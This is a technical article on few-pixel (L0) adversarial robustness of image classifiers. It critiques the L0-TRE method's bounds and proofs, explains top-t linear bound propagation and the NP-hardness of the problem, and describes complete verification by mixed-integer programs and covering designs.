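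The paper treats this as evidence that one cheap round gives a good approximation. For that network it did, on average. The average hides large errors on individual images, however, and the authors picked out one of the worst. After round 1, its lower bound was 1 and the best attack changed 27 of its 196 pixels. Wu gives the rest of its history:

| Round | Lower bound | Pixels changed by the best attack | Midpoint |
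|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Searching pairs of pixels reduced the attack from 27 pixels to 3. Single-pixel tests were evidently a poor guide to which pixels work well together on this digit.

Both versions of the paper state that the "uncertainty radius" fell from 26 to 1 between the first two rounds. Those figures are the full gap between the bounds. Both versions define the uncertainty radius as half that gap, so it fell from 13 to 0.5. The proportional improvement is the same, but a reader who applies the definition to the reported 26 would think the bounds were 52 pixels apart instead of 26.

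The last row of the table comes from confusing the safe radius with the nearest adversarial distance. By the end of round 2, the algorithm had found no label change with two pixels changed, but it had found a misclassified image with three changed. If the lower bound is right, the nearest adversarial distance is 3 and the safe radius is 2. Round 3 could add nothing, yet it requires up to 79 million evaluations for this image.

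Wu's thesis sets the "maximum safe radius" to t when round t finds a label change, while the two papers set it to t − 1. The final value of 3 for the hard image fits the thesis's convention. If the average of 2.1 follows it too, the small network's average safe radius was about 1.1 pixels by the papers' definition.

The confusion also affects the midpoints. Consider a digit that survives every one-pixel change but has a known two-pixel attack. Its bounds are 1 and 2, so it contributes 1.5 to the estimate after round 1. If round 2 then counts the gap as closed at 2, the digit's contribution rises to 2, although round 2 has added no information about it. This may explain some of the rise from 1.97 to 2.1.

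Ruan and colleagues then ran two rounds on 2,400 full-size digits, using a larger network with tens of thousands of hidden neurons and 99.16% test accuracy. They report tight estimates for most of these images. The bounds took longer to meet on the larger images, as the counts above would suggest.

### The attack on its own

The algorithm's upper-bound part is also a few-pixel attack. Ruan and colleagues compared it with five other tools on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used only round 1 and a coarser grid step of 0.5, which gives two values per pixel.

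On CIFAR-10 their attack changed 2.62 pixels on average, the fewest of any tool. On MNIST it took a hundredth of the time of Carlini and Wagner's attack. It changed fewer pixels on MNIST than three of the five other tools, and about as many as DeepGame and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The 2018 paper's claim that the method "dominates all existing approaches" for this distance is therefore too strong, at least for pixels changed on MNIST.

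The CIFAR-10 network was an easy target. It labelled 99.83% of its training images correctly but only 78.30% of the test images, and it was trained without any defence against attacks. The figure of 2.62 shows how fragile such a network can be, but not how well the attack would work against a network trained to resist changes to a few pixels.

### Five large networks and one fox

Ruan and colleagues also tried the method on five networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 and ResNet101. They ran only round 1, with a grid step of 0.3, and compared the networks on one photograph of a kit fox. The reported robustness ranged from 2 for AlexNet to 15 for VGG-16.

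For AlexNet, the search found a two-pixel change that altered the label but no one-pixel change that did, so the safe radius is 1 if the one-pixel search was complete. A lower bound of 1 and a two-pixel attack were accepted as a final answer here, but not for the hard digit.

The figure for VGG-16 is much less certain. After one round the lower bound is at most 1, so 15 is either the size of an attack or the midpoint between 1 and the size of a larger attack. Either way, we can't conclude that VGG-16 is robust to 14 changed pixels, because a better attack might need only three.

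The ranking of the five networks depends almost entirely on how well a greedy attack happened to work on one photograph. Ruan and colleagues observed that the deeper network of each similar pair (VGG-19 against VGG-16, and ResNet101 against ResNet50) was less robust. That could be true in general, but this experiment is very weak evidence for it.

Round 1 also gives a useful map of the pixels the network is sensitive to, drawn from the largest fall in confidence at each pixel. Wu read the maps for the fox image as showing that AlexNet and VGG-19 were sensitive to parts of the background, while the other three networks responded more to the animal's outline.

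### The same networks, opposite lessons

A further experiment compared seven MNIST networks with different designs, on 1,000 test images and for two rounds. The 2018 paper and Wu's thesis list the same seven test accuracies, from 97.75% to 99.41%, but draw opposite conclusions about what makes a network robust:

| Design choice | Ruan and colleagues | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| More convolutional layers (layers that apply one small filter across the image) | Less robust: network 6 is well below network 5 | Probably more robust: the average rises from network 3 to network 6 |
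| Batch normalisation (rescaling values inside the network) | May help: network 3 is above network 2 | May harm: the average drops from network 2 to network 3 |

The two accounts can't both describe the same measurements correctly. Wu doesn't explain the reversal, so neither conclusion is a sound basis for designing a network. In both accounts, a network with higher test accuracy can be less robust, and a single pair of networks is enough to show this.

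### What a grid can prove

Ruan and colleagues state without qualification that if the lower bound is l, no change to l or fewer pixels can alter the label. However, the algorithm tests only a few values per pixel, and an untested value between them could alter the label.

Suppose a network's margin is 0.2 both when a certain pixel is at 0.5 and when it is at 0.75. Whether the margin can fall below zero in between depends on how fast it can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the image by a distance δ never changes the function's value by more than Kδ. If the margin has K = 2, it could fall by as much as 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 between 0.5 and the midpoint, 0.625. The margin at the midpoint could therefore be −0.05, and a grid with a step of 0.25 would miss the label change.

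The same reasoning gives a condition for a valid proof. Let ε be the grid step, and let x* be the most dangerous image that can be made by changing a given set of t pixels. If the grid covers the whole range of values, some tested image is within ε/2 of x* at each of the t pixels. Its L2 distance from x* is then at most

√(t × (ε/2)²) = (ε/2)√t.

The margin at that tested image can exceed the margin at x* by at most K(ε/2)√t. The lowest margin on the grid is no higher than the margin at that tested image, so

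true lowest margin ≥ lowest margin on the grid − K(ε/2)√t.

The grid proves the set safe only if its lowest margin is greater than K(ε/2)√t. For a step of 0.25, the requirement is:

| Pixels changed | The lowest margin on the grid must exceed | Largest K for which this is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 K | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.177 K | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.217 K | 4.6 |

The limits in the last column follow because the margin between two confidences can't exceed 1. If the network's margin changes faster than the limit for a given grid size anywhere in the region searched, this argument can't prove safety with that grid, even if every tested image gets the right label with full confidence.

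The 2018 paper contains the main part of this argument. Its second theorem bounds the difference between the lowest value on a grid and the true lowest value by the Lipschitz constant times the half-step error. The algorithm never uses this result and raises the lower bound whenever the top change keeps the label, however small the remaining margin. The paper also reports no Lipschitz constants for its networks, so readers can't check which of its lower bounds have a large enough margin to cover this error.

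A finer grid can fix this, but the number of evaluations rises quickly. Suppose K is 20 and the lowest margin found for two pixels is 0.3. The condition 20 × (ε/2) × √2 < 0.3 requires a step below about 0.021, which means 48 values per pixel instead of four. Round 2 on a full-size digit would then take about 707 million evaluations, 144 times as many as before. The user would also need a reliable value of K, and an estimate made by sampling slopes could be too low.

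When pixels are stored as one of 256 levels, a program can try every level and needs no Lipschitz constant. On a full-size digit, checking all one-pixel changes takes 784 × 255 = 199,920 evaluations, which is easily feasible. Checking all two-pixel changes takes about 20 billion, or five and a half hours at a million per second. The result would cover only images stored this way, whereas the definition used by Ruan and colleagues allows any pixel value between 0 and 1.

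### The largest fall may not be the most dangerous

The other gap would remain even if the algorithm could test every possible pixel value. L0-TRE ranks changes by how much they reduce confidence in the original label, then checks only the top-ranked change. With three or more labels, a change that reduces this confidence less can still be the one that alters the classification, because the classification changes when any other label's confidence exceeds the original's.

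Imagine a classifier with three labels and two possible changes to the same number of pixels:

| | Original label | Second label | Third label | Fall | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – | 0.35 |
| Change P | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change Q | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

P causes the larger fall in confidence, so the algorithm puts it first. The lost confidence is split between two other labels, and neither overtakes the original. Because the label has not changed, the algorithm raises the lower bound. But Q changes the label with the same number of pixels, so the new lower bound is false.

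The published proof goes wrong at this point. It assumes, for contradiction, that an adversarial image exists within the lower bound. It correctly states that the set of pixels changed in that image must appear somewhere in the sorted list, and that the set at the top must have at least as large a fall. It then concludes that the top change must also be misclassified, since a smaller fall was enough to change the label. P and Q show that this doesn't follow.

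With only two labels, the step is valid. The confidences add up to 1, so the original label loses first place exactly when its confidence drops below 0.5, and a larger drop always means a smaller margin. With more labels, the original label still stays in first place if its lowest confidence is above 0.5, because the other confidences then add up to less than 0.5. With ten labels, as in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the original label can be in first place with a confidence barely above 0.1, so the check is unreliable whenever the lowest confidence found is between 0.1 and 0.5.

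Ranking by margin fixes the step. In the example, Q has the lower margin, so it ranks first and the algorithm finds the label change. In general, if the lowest margin among all tested images is positive, every tested image keeps its label. Ranking by margin needs no extra evaluations, because the network already computes the scores of all labels.

The margin has to be used both to choose which combination of values L0-TRE keeps for each pixel set and to sort the sets afterwards. If P and Q were two ways of changing the same pixels, the algorithm would discard Q before sorting, so using the margin only to sort would not recover Q.

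With both repairs, a round that tests every set of t pixels has three possible results:

- The lowest margin is above K(ε/2)√t. No change to t pixels alters the label, and the lower bound rises to t.
- The lowest margin is negative. Some tested image is misclassified, and the safe radius is at most t − 1.
- The lowest margin lies between zero and K(ε/2)√t, or equals one of them. The round is undecided, and the program needs a finer grid or a better limit on the slope.

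The published algorithm has no third result. Whenever the top change keeps the label, it counts the round as safe.

These objections come from reading the proof and don't show that any particular lower bound in the experiments is wrong. A program that ranked by margin would also avoid the second flaw, regardless of what the paper describes. But the later publications don't correct the argument. The 2019 version by Ruan and colleagues uses the same check and refers to the 2018 appendix for the convergence analysis. Wu repeats the reasoning in 2020, arguing that if the most sensitive set of pixels can't change the label, no other set can. The front page of Ruan and colleagues' code repository lists the case studies but no correction.

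### Why the upper bounds survive

Neither objection affects the upper bounds, because each bound comes from an actual misclassified image. A coarse grid or a poor ranking can make the attack use more pixels than necessary, but the resulting bound is still valid.

The experiments therefore still give upper bounds on the safe radius for the networks they tested. The hard digit has a safe radius of at most 2, and AlexNet's safe radius on the fox photograph is at most 1. On the CIFAR-10 images where the attack succeeded, it changed an average of 2.62 pixels, so the average safe radius for those images is at most 1.62.

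Ruan and colleagues also claim that the upper bounds never get worse from one round to the next. In their proof, they again assume that a larger fall in confidence indicates a better attack, which need not be true. A program can guarantee that the bounds never get worse by storing the smallest attack found so far.

Their claim that the two bounds eventually meet needs qualification. If the search inside each pixel set were exact and used margins, the bounds would meet by round r + 1, because that round would include the nearest adversarial image. Searching a fixed grid doesn't guarantee this. If every adversarial image with r + 1 changed pixels lies between grid points, the search will miss them all, raise the lower bound too far, and perhaps never find the attack that would reveal the error.

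## How can a network be bounded over all few-pixel changes at once?

L0-TRE tests pixel sets one at a time, and it can miss an adversarial image that lies between two grid values. Linear bound propagation, a standard technique for verifying neural networks, avoids both problems by computing a lower bound on the margin that holds for every image in the ball. A positive bound therefore proves the whole ball safe. The technique is incomplete, so a zero or negative bound leaves the ball undecided.

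Only one step of the technique depends on the shape of the ball, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen showed how to do that step exactly for L0. Their rule is short and quick to compute, but by itself it proves little on most of the networks they tested, even when only one pixel may change.

### Straight lines in place of neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total n through a nonlinear function. The networks here use ReLU, which outputs n when n is positive and 0 otherwise.

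Suppose the verifier already knows that n stays between l and u for every image in the ball. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always outputs n. If u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier traps the output between two straight lines:

- The upper line is u(n − l)/(u − l), which rises from 0 at n = l to u at n = u.
- The lower line is either 0 or n, whichever leaves the smaller gap.

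The margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. To find a lower limit for it, the verifier replaces each positively weighted output with its lower line and each negatively weighted output with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats the replacement until only pixel values remain, then minimizes the resulting function over the ball.

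Consider a network with two pixels, each free to take any value from 0 to 1. Its two neurons output h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its margin is 2 − h₁ − 1.5h₂. Both totals lie between −1 and 1, so each upper line is half the total plus 0.5. Substituting these lines gives

margin ≥ 2 − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5] − 1.5[0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5] = 0.75 + 0.25(x₁ − x₂).

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where it equals 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 everywhere, so every image keeps its label.

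A simpler method, interval bound propagation, passes only the range of each neuron to the next layer. Here both outputs range from 0 to 1, so the method gives 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and proves nothing. It ignores that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large, but the lines capture this because they are functions of the same pixels. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended linear bound propagation to networks of any structure in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, and also noted that interval bounds can be very loose.

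The verifier finds l and u for each neuron by the same procedure, layer by layer from the first. Deng and colleagues prove by induction that this is sound. The first layer's totals are linear in the pixels, so their ranges are exact. If the ranges are valid up to some layer, the lines built on them are valid too, and so are the ranges for the next layer. The argument uses the ball only where the verifier minimizes or maximizes a linear function over it, so we need to change only that step to adapt the method to L0.

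### Why the box fails

Most verifiers of this kind use a box, which gives each pixel i its own range from aᵢ to bᵢ. Let xᵢ be the pixel's original value and wᵢ its weight in the linear function. The pixel's contribution is the largest reduction it can cause:

dᵢ = min( wᵢ(aᵢ − xᵢ), wᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ) ).

A contribution is never positive, because a pixel can always keep its original value. In a box, all pixels can take their worst values at once, so the minimum is the function's value at the original image plus the sum of the contributions.

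This works well for small L-infinity changes, where every range is narrow. But the smallest box around an L0 ball is the whole space of allowed images, so for an MNIST digit the verifier would add up 784 contributions even if the attacker can change only five pixels. If each contribution were −0.02, the verifier would allow for a drop of 15.68, although changing five pixels could lower the result by only 0.1.

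An L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute differences, is another convex region that can contain the L0 ball. But it also includes points where one pixel changes by the full limit, which puts it far outside its allowed range.

### The smallest convex region

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved that the convex hull of the L0 ball is the overlap of the box and a polytope (a solid with flat faces) that resembles an L1 ball. The polytope measures each pixel's change as a fraction of the room it had in that direction:

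δᵢ = (distance moved) / (distance from xᵢ to the end of the range on that side).

With a range of −1 to 1, a pixel that moves from 0 to 0.3 uses 0.3 of its room. One that moves from 0.7 to 0.3 uses 0.4/1.7, or about 0.235. The polytope contains every point whose fractions add up to at most t, the number of pixels that may change. The theorem is then

convex hull of the L0 ball of radius t = box ∩ { δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_d ≤ t }.

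Take three pixels, all at 0, with a range of −1 to 1 and t = 2. The box is a cube, and the L0 ball consists of three square sheets that cross at its centre. The corners of the sheets, such as (1, 1, 0), are the midpoints of the cube's 12 edges. Slicing off the cube's eight corners through these midpoints leaves the hull. The corner (1, 1, 1) is outside it because its fractions add up to 3. The point (0.6, 0.7, 0.7) is inside because its fractions add up to 2. All three of its pixels have changed, so it is not in the L0 ball, but it is a weighted average of three images that are:

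0.3 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.6, 0.7, 0.7).

Without the cube, the polytope is an octahedron. Its six tips, such as (2, 0, 0), are twice as far from the centre as any pixel value can go, and the cube cuts them off. If the original pixels are not in the middle of their ranges, the octahedron is lopsided, with longer tips in the directions where the pixels have more room to change.

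Half of the proof is short. Every image in the L0 ball lies in the box. It also lies in the polytope, because it has at most t changed pixels, each with a fraction of at most 1. Both regions are convex, so their overlap is a convex region that contains the ball and therefore its convex hull.

The other half shows that the overlap contains nothing else. It uses extreme points, which are points of a region that do not lie halfway between two other points of it. A closed, bounded convex region is the hull of its extreme points, so it is enough to show that every extreme point of the overlap belongs to the L0 ball. Suppose that at some point of the overlap, one pixel lies strictly between its original value and the end of its range:

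- If the fractions add up to less than t, the pixel can move slightly in either direction without leaving the overlap. The point lies halfway between the two results, so it is not extreme.
- If the fractions add up to exactly t, a second pixel must also have a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, because t is a whole number. One pixel can then move outward while the other moves back by the same fraction, or the reverse. For example, (1, 0.6, 0.4) lies halfway between (1, 0.7, 0.3) and (1, 0.5, 0.5), so it is not extreme.

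At an extreme point, then, every pixel is either unchanged or at the end of its range. Each changed pixel has a fraction of 1, so at most t pixels have changed and the point is in the L0 ball.

### The t worst pixels

The value of a linear function at a weighted average of images is the same average of its values at those images. It therefore cannot be lower anywhere in the hull than at the lowest image in the ball. As with the two linear classifiers earlier, that image changes the t pixels with the most negative contributions:

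lowest value over the ball = value at the original image + sum of the t most negative dᵢ.

The t largest possible increases give the highest value in the same way. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this "top-t" bound propagation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as it does for the box, and the two took about the same time in their tests.

We can derive the rule without the theorem. The theorem shows that no other convex region would give a tighter bound, because the rule already gives the exact minimum over the smallest one. Any remaining looseness comes from the lines that replace the ReLUs.

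For colour images, a pixel's contribution is the sum of the contributions of its three channels. For a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), with weights of 0.5 on red, −0.2 on green and 0.4 on blue, removing the red lowers the function by 0.5, and adding full green lowers it by another 0.2. The blue value is already 0 and cannot fall, so the pixel's contribution is −0.7. The rule then picks the t worst pixels as before. In the hull, each pixel now counts toward the budget by the largest of its three fractions, because changing a second channel of the same pixel uses no more of the budget.

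### A worked example

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the rule on a small network with three inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. The original image is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), each pixel ranges from −1 to 1, and two pixels may change. They aim to prove that the output never falls below zero.

The first neuron's total is 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which equals −0.6 − 0 + 4.55 = 3.95 at the original image. The contributions are:

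| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Worst value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −0.3 | 2 | −1 | 2 × (−0.7) = −1.4 |
| y₂ | 0 | −3 | 1 | −3 × 1 = −3 |
| y₃ | 0.65 | 7 | −1 | 7 × (−1.65) = −11.55 |

The box uses all three contributions, and the top-t rule uses the worst two. Over the polytope alone, the minimum uses the single worst contribution t times, because nothing stops one pixel from using the whole budget. The upper bounds follow in the same way from the largest increases, which are 2.6, 3 and 2.45:

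| | Box | Top-t rule | Polytope alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the total | 3.95 − 15.95 = −12 | 3.95 − 14.55 = −10.6 | 3.95 − 23.1 = −19.15 |
| Upper bound on the total | 12 | 9.55 | 9.95 |
| Height of the upper ReLU line at n = 0 | 6.00 | 5.02 | 6.55 |

The true ReLU output at n = 0 is 0, so the last row shows how much error the upper line can introduce. The top-t rule therefore gives both tighter lines at each neuron and a tighter minimum at the end. Over the box, the network's output ranges from −1 to 32, which doesn't prove that it is always positive. With the top-t rule, it ranges from 0.05 to 31.15, so it is always positive. The polytope alone doesn't prove this either.

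### Almost the same volume, much worse bounds

The polytope looks like a good substitute for the hull, because in high dimensions the two have almost the same volume. For d greyscale pixels and t = 2, the formulas of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give

volume of hull / volume of polytope = 1 − d/2ᵈ.

This ratio is 0.625 for three pixels and 0.99998 for 20. For an MNIST digit with t = 5, less than one part in 10⁷³ of the polytope lies outside the hull. The box is more than 10¹³⁸² times as large as either. None of these ratios depends on the original image.

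Yet in the worked example, the polytope gives a looser lower bound (−19.15) than the box (−12). A linear function always reaches its minimum over the polytope at one of its corners, or tips. The worst tip here leaves the first two pixels unchanged and moves the third by twice its available room, from 0.65 to −2.65. The neuron's total there is 2 × (−0.3) + 7 × (−2.65) = −19.15, but no allowed image has a pixel value below −1.

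A tip of the polytope can extend far and still have almost no volume. The part of the polytope where a given pixel is outside its range has the same volume as the whole polytope scaled by 1 − 1/t in every direction, so its share of the total volume is (1 − 1/t)ᵈ. For an MNIST digit with t = 5, that share is about 10⁻⁷⁶, even though the tip extends to five times the pixel's available room.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen saw the effect on real networks. They chose random groups of up to 200 pixels, held all other pixels fixed and tried to prove that no change to t pixels in the group could alter the label. With t above 4, proofs using the box succeeded more often than proofs using the polytope alone. The top-t rule always did at least as well as the box and often better, especially for large groups or small t.

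### Earlier versions of the rule

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower version of the rule, and only in a network's first layer. It bounds each neuron's total by its value at the original image, plus or minus the sum of the neuron's t largest absolute weights. This bound is valid but looser than necessary because it treats every pixel as if it could move by 1 in both directions, when a black pixel, for example, can only get brighter. Later layers use plain intervals.

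Xu and colleagues combined the rule with linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that both earlier versions assume greyscale images with values from 0 to 1. Their version allows any range and any number of channels.

The assumption about the range can cause false proofs. Deng and colleagues found that Xu and colleagues' software, auto_LiRPA, reported "Verified" for some images that had known adversarial examples within the budget. Its L0 code assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 even when the user specifies other limits, but many networks take standardized inputs, whose pixel values have been shifted and rescaled. If the true range is, say, −0.4 to 2.8, the software underestimates how far a pixel can move and may set the lower limit on the margin too high. This coding error does not affect the soundness of the underlying method.

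### What the rule proves by itself

To see how far the rule goes without further help, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied it to the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, with one changed pixel. An existing complete verifier supplied the number of images that are in fact safe:

| Network | Correctly labelled | Safe for any one-pixel change | Proved safe by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
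| MNIST, fully connected* | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional* | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional* | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional* | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional* | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional* | 70 | 61 | 0 |

\* Trained on adversarial examples. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing.

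On the fully connected network, the rule verifies all but three of the 97 safe images. On the CIFAR-10 network, it verifies none of the 61 images, although all have a safe radius of at least 1.

The rule is exact for linear functions, so these failures come from the lines. Each neuron's lines must allow for a change to the pixel that affects that neuron most, and different neurons can depend on different pixels. In an example with ten pixels, all at 0.5 with a range of 0 to 1, ten neurons have outputs hᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5), and the margin is 1 minus the sum of the outputs. If one pixel changes, at most one output rises from 0 to 0.5, so the true lowest margin is 0.5. But each neuron's upper line has a height of 0.25 at the original image. The ten lines add up to 2.5 before any pixel changes, and the worst one-pixel change adds another 0.25. The verifier can therefore guarantee only that the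 margin is at least 1 − 2.75 = −1.75.

This problem is worse in convolutional networks because their early neurons take input from only a small patch of the image. If a neuron weights nine pixels equally, one pixel accounts for a ninth of their total possible effect, compared with about 0.1% if it weighted 784 pixels equally. Deng and colleagues similarly argue that the linear functions in convolutional networks have nonzero weights on only a few pixels, so a small budget covers a large part of the possible change. They also find looser bounds in larger, deeper networks and on colour images, where each changed pixel alters three values.

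Training can make the bounds more useful. Chiang and colleagues trained fully connected networks to do well under their own, looser bound. On MNIST, they certified 86.8% of test images against 10 changed pixels, with 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, they certified 25.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 37.0%. The CIFAR-10 result may cover only 10 changed colour values, not 10 changed pixels, because the formula as written adds up weights on individual colour values. Convolutional networks again did worse. With four changed pixels on MNIST, 75.9% of images were certified, compared with 90.8% for fully connected networks, even though they had enlarged the convolutional network's first-layer filters from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 pixels to tighten the bounds.

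A verifier can also reduce the error by splitting the ball into smaller parts. In the ten-neuron example, if the verifier handles each pixel separately, the other nine outputs are fixed at 0 and the bound is exactly 0.5. Complete verifiers split the ball into groups of pixels for this reason, and using the top-t rule within each group made one of them 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

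## How is the few-pixel safe radius computed exactly, and how far does that reach?

Linear bounds leave many balls undecided. A complete verifier splits an undecided ball into smaller parts until it has proved every part safe or found a misclassified image. Running it with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the exact safe radius, which is the last budget it proves safe. An attack can shorten the process, because if it finds a misclassified image with k changed pixels, the verifier only has to check budgets below k.

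The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a verifier to be fast on every network. But FocusBranch, the verifier Deng and colleagues built, settles almost all cases at 3 and 4 pixels on small networks, and more than half at 6.

### What a proof of hardness needs

Ruan and colleagues state that computing the safe radius is NP-hard, but their proof only gives the running time of a grid search. If each of n pixels can take 1/ε values, trying every combination for every set of pixels takes about (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ evaluations. This is an upper limit on the work required, and a much faster method could still exist. For example, sorting a list by trying every possible order also takes an enormous number of steps, but there are much faster ways to sort.

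They also conclude that L0 is harder than L1 or L2, for which they give a grid search complexity of (1/ε)ⁿ. The extra 1 in the L0 count appears only because that count treats "unchanged" as one more value for each pixel, so it isn't evidence that either problem is harder.

A hardness proof translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one, so a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and a method for one would yield methods for all the others.

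*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because a program that splits each neuron into its two cases may have to solve 2ⁿ linear problems for n neurons. The Reluplex program delays these splits, and in the paper's tests it could ignore many of the neurons. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that it may still need exponentially many splits in the worst case.

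Katz and colleagues consider properties expressed as linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Such conditions can describe an L-infinity ball, but an L0 ball is not convex and needs its own proof.

### Finding the nearest image can solve a graph problem

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, for ReLU networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k inputs can flip the network's output. They call this problem "minimum change required". It is the same as asking whether the L0 ball of radius k contains a misclassified image.

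Their proof starts from vertex cover, a standard NP-complete problem. Given some points joined by lines, it asks whether k of the points can together touch every line. Take four points in a row, A–B–C–D, with three lines between them. Give each point a pixel, start with all four pixels black, and let the margin of the original label be

margin = ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(1 − b − c) + ReLU(1 − c − d) − 0.5.

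Each ReLU stands for one line and outputs 1 if the pixels at both ends are black and 0 if either is white. The margin is 2.5 at the original image, 0.5 after B turns white and −0.5 after C turns white too. No single point touches all three lines, so no single pixel can change the label. The nearest adversarial distance is therefore 2, which is also the size of the smallest vertex cover, and the safe radius is 1.

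The same construction works for any set of points and lines. A fast program for computing the safe radius would therefore also find the smallest vertex cover quickly.

This example simplifies the network that Barceló and colleagues use and extends their result to grey values. Making a pixel brighter never increases any of the three terms, so an attacker who changes a pixel gains nothing by choosing an intermediate value over full white. The problem therefore remains NP-hard when pixels can take any value from 0 to 1.

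The safe radius is much easier to compute for some other classifiers. For a linear classifier, it is enough to try changing the k most harmful inputs. Barceló and colleagues show that a decision tree, which tests one input at a time, needs only a single pass from the leaves to the root. At each test, the program compares the number of changes needed along the two branches, adding one for the branch that the original image does not take.

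### Does a small budget make it easier?

For a fixed k, the number of k-pixel sets grows polynomially with the number of pixels, but the exponent is k, and an MNIST digit already has 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. A more useful method would keep the exponent fixed as k grows. Such a method exists for vertex cover, where checking for a cover of k vertices takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the graph. A comparable method for neural networks could make five-pixel proofs fast even on large images.

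Barceló and colleagues give evidence against this. They show that for six-layer networks, even when the weights have few digits, the problem is at least as hard as a class of problems that have no such method if standard but unproved conjectures hold.

They also study the case where the attacker may change only a given set of inputs. Deciding whether the label always stays the same is coNP-complete, so a misclassified input is quick to check, but no short proof of safety is known in general. Dividing an L0 ball into sets of pixels therefore leaves pieces that can still be hard to check.

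All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network. The complete verifiers below rely on most pieces of the problem being easy to solve.

### Settling one piece exactly

The smallest part of the ball these verifiers use is a flat piece in which only one particular set of k pixels can change. If linear bounds can't prove the piece safe, the verifier turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers.

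Suppose a neuron's total n can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program represents its output h with a switch z that must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ n
- h ≤ uz
- h ≤ n − l(1 − z)

If z = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal n. If z = 0, the first and third force h to equal 0. Together, the conditions describe the ReLU exactly. The verifier adds the condition that some other label scores at least as high as the original label, then uses a solver to search for an image that meets all the conditions. If no such image exists, the piece is safe.

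The solver first lets z take fractional values. The last two conditions then reduce to h ≤ u(n − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line from linear bound propagation. If this looser problem has no solution, the piece is safe. Otherwise the solver chooses a switch, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and 1 in another, and repeats this on both.

A neuron needs a switch only if its total can be either positive or negative. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the computation required for complete verification as exponential in the number of such neurons. When only a few pixels can change, many neurons' totals keep the same sign, so the program needs fewer switches.

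A mixed-integer program can also describe the whole L0 ball. It needs an extra switch for each pixel that allows the pixel to change, and a condition that at most k of these switches are on. Deng and colleagues tried a program for the whole ball with k from 3 to 6. It proved 1,245 of 1,817 cases on fully connected MNIST networks but none on convolutional networks.

### Covering many pixel sets with a few larger ones

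A proof that any changes to pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4 are safe also covers every pair of pixels among those four. A verifier can therefore check a few large sets instead of every small one, as long as each small set lies inside at least one large set. A family of large sets with this property is called a covering design.

Suppose an image has six pixels and the attacker can change two. There are 15 pairs, but three sets of four pixels cover them all:

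{1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 5, 6}.

If the verifier proves all three sets safe, the whole ball of radius 2 is safe. Suppose instead that it can't prove {1, 2, 3, 4} safe. This doesn't mean that a two-pixel attack exists, because the failed check may have allowed all four pixels to change at once. The verifier covers the pairs in the failed set with smaller sets:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4}.

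If only {1, 3, 4} fails this time, the verifier splits it into the pairs {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. The pairs {1, 3} and {3, 4} lie inside sets it has already proved safe, so only {1, 4} still needs checking. If the linear bounds fail on that pair too, a mixed-integer program either finds a misclassified image or proves that none exists.

The savings are much larger on a real image. Dividing the 2.4 trillion five-pixel sets of an MNIST digit by the number inside each larger set gives the fewest larger sets that could possibly cover them all:

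| Pixels in each larger set | Five-pixel sets inside it | Fewest larger sets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 trillion |
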